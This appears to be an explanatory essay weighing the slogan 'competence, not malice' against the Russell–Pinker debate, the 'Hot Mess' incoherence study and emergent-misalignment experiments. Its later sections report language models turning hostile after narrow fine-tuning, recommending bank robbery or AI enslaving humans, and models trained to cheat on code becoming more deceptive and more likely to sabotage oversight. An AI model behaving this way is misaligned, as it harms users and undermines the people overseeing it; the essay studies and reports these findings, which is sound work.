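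Another list of myths, Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence Is Wrong*, included a critic of the argument, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. He doubted that a machine could know that destroying humanity was the result of a design fault and still feel compelled to do it. He argued that a machine that tolerated such contradictions would have done so throughout its existence and would have become too stupid to be dangerous. Peter McIntyre and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute disagreed because they thought AIs are largely bound by their programming. FLI's page doesn't include this dispute, although it is the sort of real disagreement between people who have thought about the subject that Tegmark wanted readers to discuss.

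### Does the slogan persuade anyone?

No known survey or experiment measures the slogan's effect. The MinutePhysics view count shows that the video reached many people, but not whether it changed their minds. The research group AI Impacts has tested whole arguments for AI risk against each other, but that wouldn't be enough to measure the slogan's effect, because readers might respond to the reasoning and ignore the phrase. A proper test would give one group an explanation with the slogan and another group the same explanation without it. It should also ask readers why a competent machine might do harm, because someone who remembered "competence, not malice" but forgot about the goals would be more worried without being better informed.

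### What has aged

On the myths page, Tegmark rejected the idea that people who worry about AI think superhuman AI is only a few years away. He wrote that most of those on record guessed it was at least decades away. They still wanted to start safety research early, rather than "the night before some programmers drinking Red Bull" switched on such a machine.

This no longer describes some of the best-known people who worry about AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its "AI 2027" scenario in April 2025. In it, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

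Other forecasts are close to Tegmark's old figures. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, thousands of AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to outperform humans at every task. Their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. The milestones differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but different definitions can't explain a gap of about twenty years. Tegmark's broader point, that the experts disagree and nobody knows, has lasted much better than his description of the worriers.

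FLI's policy has changed even more. Its "Benefits & Risks" page describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. FLI said the best way to win that race was to support safety research, not to hold back the technology. In March 2023 it published an open letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, asking for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. *Our Position on AI* (2024) went further and supported a moratorium on superintelligence for at least 15 years. FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, dated September 2025 on its website, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement had 134,015 signatures in November 2026.

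The slogan is compatible with both policies because it describes a danger but not how likely it is. Hawking wrote that people would be in trouble "if" a superintelligent AI's goals differed from theirs, which leaves open the possibility of getting the goals right. Tegmark's comparison with home insurance was enough to support a research budget. A ban needs a much more pessimistic premise, because it would also delay whatever good a safe superintelligence could do. By 2024 the Future of Life Institute had such a premise, describing superintelligent AI as likely to be "unpredictable, uncontrollable, unalignable and ungovernable by existing institutions".

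FLI's account of public opinion has changed as well. In his TED talk, Tegmark said he was struck that most people in a recent poll wanted humanity to build superintelligence. That poll was probably the survey on his book's website, which visitors chose to take. The institute now cites a poll in which Americans don't want it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, its main page on the subject in November 2026, still says that the danger has nothing to do with "evil robots or sentient machines", but it no longer includes the slogan. It warns that in the short term AI could help people who want to do harm, such as bioterrorists. For the longer term, it says that "the risk comes from greater intelligence itself". That sentence leaves out the condition about goals, but the next paragraph restores it through examples, including an AI that uses drastic methods to maximise a company's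 profits and another that pursues an altruistic aim destructively.

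## Does the slogan hold up?

"Competence, not malice" is easier to defend as a claim that a machine can do great harm without hating anyone than as a ranking of dangers in which competence is the real risk and malice is a distraction.

### Malicious people

The Future of Life Institute's "Benefits & Risks" page lists two main dangers, and its conclusion that the concern isn't malevolence fits only one of them, an AI that carries out a beneficial task destructively. The other is autonomous weapons in the wrong hands, where someone malicious can use a machine that has no malice of its own.

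The page's account of weapons includes some harm without malice. An arms race could lead to a war nobody intended, and weapons that an enemy can't easily turn off might also escape their owners' control. But the problem of weapons having the wrong owner remains.

Russell has explained why greater capability makes that problem worse. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast debate with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, he said that a hundred million or more Kalashnikov rifles are in private hands. They haven't killed a large part of humanity, because each one needs a person to carry it, and a million soldiers need millions more people to feed, train and transport them. Autonomous weapons don't need all those people, so a small group could launch a million of them.

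Russell also thought autonomous weapons would be cheap. He estimated that armies in the Second World War fired about 3,000 bullets for each person who died, which would cost about $1,000 today. He argued that autonomous weapons would be cheaper even if only a quarter of them found and killed someone. At that rate, each weapon would have to cost less than $250 to be cheaper than the bullets alone, though Russell pointed out that armies also pay for guns and aircraft.

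Russell was answering Pinker, who had said people should compare smart weapons with the artillery and bombing that have already killed millions, not with an idealised present. Pinker has also argued that political repression depends much more on laws and norms than on technology. If he is right, people's intentions matter even more, which counts against a slogan that sets malice aside.

People with bad intentions can also alter an AI system that its developer trained to behave well. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and change them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) took Google's Gemma 3 27B and amplified a single pattern in its internal activity, one associated with requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. The model then gave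 harmful or hostile answers 62 percent of the time on a set of open-ended questions. The experiment shows that someone who has a model's weights may be able to undo much of its good behaviour. It doesn't show that criminals are doing this, or that such answers would help them commit a crime.

The best defence of Hawking is that the teacher had asked him about evil AI, not evil people. He was ruling out malice in the machine, and in another answer he discussed owners who might keep the wealth that machines produce. Outside that conversation, "the real risk" sounds like a comparison of all the dangers from AI, and read that way it is wrong. Competence and human malice aren't separate risks, because a more competent machine is more useful to a malicious person.

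### Too clever to misunderstand?

Pinker accepts half of the argument behind the slogan. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He thinks people who fear power-hungry machines confuse intelligence with drives that natural selection gave humans.

Pinker rejects the other half, the fear that a machine could cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly chosen goal. He calls such stories "self-refuting" because they depend on two premises he finds absurd. People would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire human brains, yet too stupid to understand a simple request. Pinker argues that weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence,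 not extras that engineers might forget to install.

Russell answered the premise about human folly with a story about Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. As Russell told it on the Future of Life Institute podcast, LeCun had said only a very foolish person would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, the practice of choosing what to show people by how likely they are to click on it. LeCun said Facebook had stopped using it years earlier because it was the incorrect objective.

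This is a good answer to the claim that clever people don't make such mistakes. But Facebook noticed the mistake and changed the objective, which is how Pinker expects engineers to behave. Pinker pointed out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the early twentieth century, largely because engineers and governments learned from failures. So the disagreement is about whether people will always get a chance to learn. Russell doubted that testing could give much confidence in a system more powerful than its testers. He said Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the multiplication circuit.

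The premise about misunderstanding has a different weakness, which is easier to see with the steps written out:

1. An AI able to take over would be extremely intelligent.
2. An extremely intelligent AI would understand what people meant by their instructions.
3. An AI that understood what people meant would do it.

Pinker argues for the second step, and it is plausible. He also needs the third, which he never defends and which conflicts with his own remark that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. A con artist has to understand what his victims want, but he robs them anyway. Similarly, a machine could know that its designers had left something out of its goal and have no reason to correct for it.

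Russell made the related complaint that if "intelligent" just means "behaves as we would wish", the problem disappears by definition, but nobody has learned how to build such a machine. Designers have usually given a machine an objective and left it to find the best way to achieve it, an approach Russell calls the standard model. He admitted some responsibility, since the first three editions of his textbook taught this approach.

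Pinker objected that real machines have several goals. A car, for instance, has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell called this a red herring because any number of goals add up to a single ranking of possible futures. Suppose a delivery robot scores each route as

2 × (minutes saved) + 10 × (safety rating) − (dollars spent)

The designers have given the robot three goals, but it combines them into one score for each route and takes the route with the highest score. Noise isn't in the formula, so the robot will wake a street at three in the morning to save a minute. Adding noise to the formula would fix that case but not others. Russell's own example of something left out was the colour of the sky. People don't include it in lists of human values because nobody is proposing to change it, but many would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

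Pinker's objection suggests a remedy. If designers could give a machine the goal of doing what people mean, better understanding would make it safer. Russell has proposed something similar, a machine designed to account for its uncertainty about what people want. He admitted that such a machine might satisfy people by changing their preferences. In either case, designers have to supply the goal, because intelligence alone does not provide it.

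Russell and Pinker disagreed less than the argument suggests. Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and either solve the problem or restrict the technology. He thought they were more likely to do so if someone talked about how things could go wrong. Pinker worried that such talk would take attention away from climate change and nuclear war, which he thought needed it more.

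### Incompetent machines

Pinker also thought that any system meant to be superintelligent would probably show "various forms of error and stupidity". The teacher who questioned Hawking had a similar worry about software that misbehaves in rare situations. On this view, Hawking was wrong to locate the risk in machines' competence, because the nearer danger is that people will trust machines with work the machines can't do reliably.

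Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested part of this idea. They worked in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, and asked whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all. They gave a model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers called the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score near 1 means its mistakes are mostly inconsistent.

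Suppose a model writes a program 30 times and a test checks each version. If all 30 fail, the error is entirely bias and the score is 0. If only 3 fail, the average failure is 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.09 and the score is 0.9.

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 real software problems, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In one example, which the team chose for its high variation, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about disconnection on almost every attempt.

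Their clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, errors in the longer attempts were still less consistent, although accuracy was about the same.

Size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers described that second trend as noisy. The researchers also trained small models, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

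In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues wrote that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The results support that forecast less well than they first appear to. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that "incoherence" here doesn't have its everyday meaning. A model that deliberately sabotaged 3 of the 30 programs, for the same reason each time, would also score 0.9. The score measures how consistent a model's failures are across attempts, and a rare failure can still be purposeful. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence.

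In a later reply under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, another member of the team defended the main finding, arguing that if a model's wrong goals vary from one attempt to the next, they are at least less likely to add up to a sustained plan. This is reasonable for a single long project, which needs many steps in the same direction. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questioned the comparison of long and short attempts. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible, so the effect might come from the questions rather than the models.

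The paper also doesn't address Russell's main worry. Hägele and colleagues divided bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. The second part is a specification error, and they believed their tasks contained no meaningful amount of it because exam questions have right answers. They feared that as models become more capable and other errors shrink, a wrong objective would account for most of the remaining error, and a highly competent system would reliably do the wrong thing.

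The objection from incompetence holds for many present failures, and Hawking's answer doesn't help with them. But he was describing a superintelligent AI, and the experiments don't show that such a system would remain incoherent. They also didn't measure whether people trust today's models too much.

### Hostile answers that nobody asked for

The other objections accept that the machine itself isn't malicious. But in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced malicious answers after extra training on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The malicious answers were to questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes included arguments that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this "emergent misalignment".

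*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming. It also reports that the effect didn't appear in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had wanted for educational purposes. The second control is particularly useful because the code was still insecure but the apparent reason for writing it had changed. This suggests that the models had picked up something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user bad code.

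Researchers at OpenAI extended the work to bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers about subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Only the incorrect answers led to broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

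Vetter and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2026 with four open models. For each subject, they trained copies of the models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice, and other copies on harmless advice as a control. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and another AI model graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that were misaligned but coherent.

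| Model | Harmful medical advice | Harmful legal advice | Harmful security advice | Harmless advice (highest of the three subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 0.0 |

Each model gave 240 answers, so 0.4 percent is a single answer. The contrast is far too large to be due to chance. However, eight questions are a narrow test, and the researchers acknowledged that critics consider this method unrealistic.

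The effect also depends on how the training is done. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports, this time mixed with ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned, in about 18 percent of its answers (±8 points). The ordinary chat suppressed the effect in the others.

These experiments count against Tegmark's remark on the myths page that the fear of machines turning evil is a "red herring". The dam builder floods the anthill because that helps to produce electricity, but recommending a bank robbery doesn't help a model give bad advice about cars. "Competence" doesn't explain the model's hostility, because the hostility isn't a side effect of pursuing the training goal too well.

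Wang and colleagues offered a better explanation. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into millions of patterns, and found one, which they called the "toxic persona", that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text it is trained on. Further training on harmful answers would then strengthen its tendency to imitate villains, since they are the characters most likely to give such answers, and the model would pick up their other behaviour too.

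Training on text about villains doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated similar patterns, and found that many were about villains and domination. Training on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but models trained on AI-written questions and answers based on them gave misaligned answers up to 10.8 percent of the time.

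None of this shows that a model feels ill will, because the experiments measured only what the models wrote. An actor can play a murderer without wanting anyone dead, and some of OpenAI's reasoning models wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona before they answered. Wang and colleagues also found that training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code was enough to bring it almost back to normal, which would be surprising if the model had a settled wish to hurt people.

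Tegmark can't rule out malice just by pointing to an absence of feeling, however. If the heat-seeking missile in his example has a goal because of how it behaves, then a machine that consistently tried to hurt people for no further purpose would be malicious for the same reason. Models that gave hostile answers to at most about a third of the questions in a laboratory don't meet that standard, but a more capable model that acted on such answers might. The claim that AI can be dangerous without malice is therefore safer than the claim that malice isn't a risk.

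Another experiment by Wang and colleagues fits the slogan better. They trained models to cheat on real coding problems. These models gave no malicious answers on the main test, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This is closer to what Russell warned about, because the training rewarded cheating rather than hostility.
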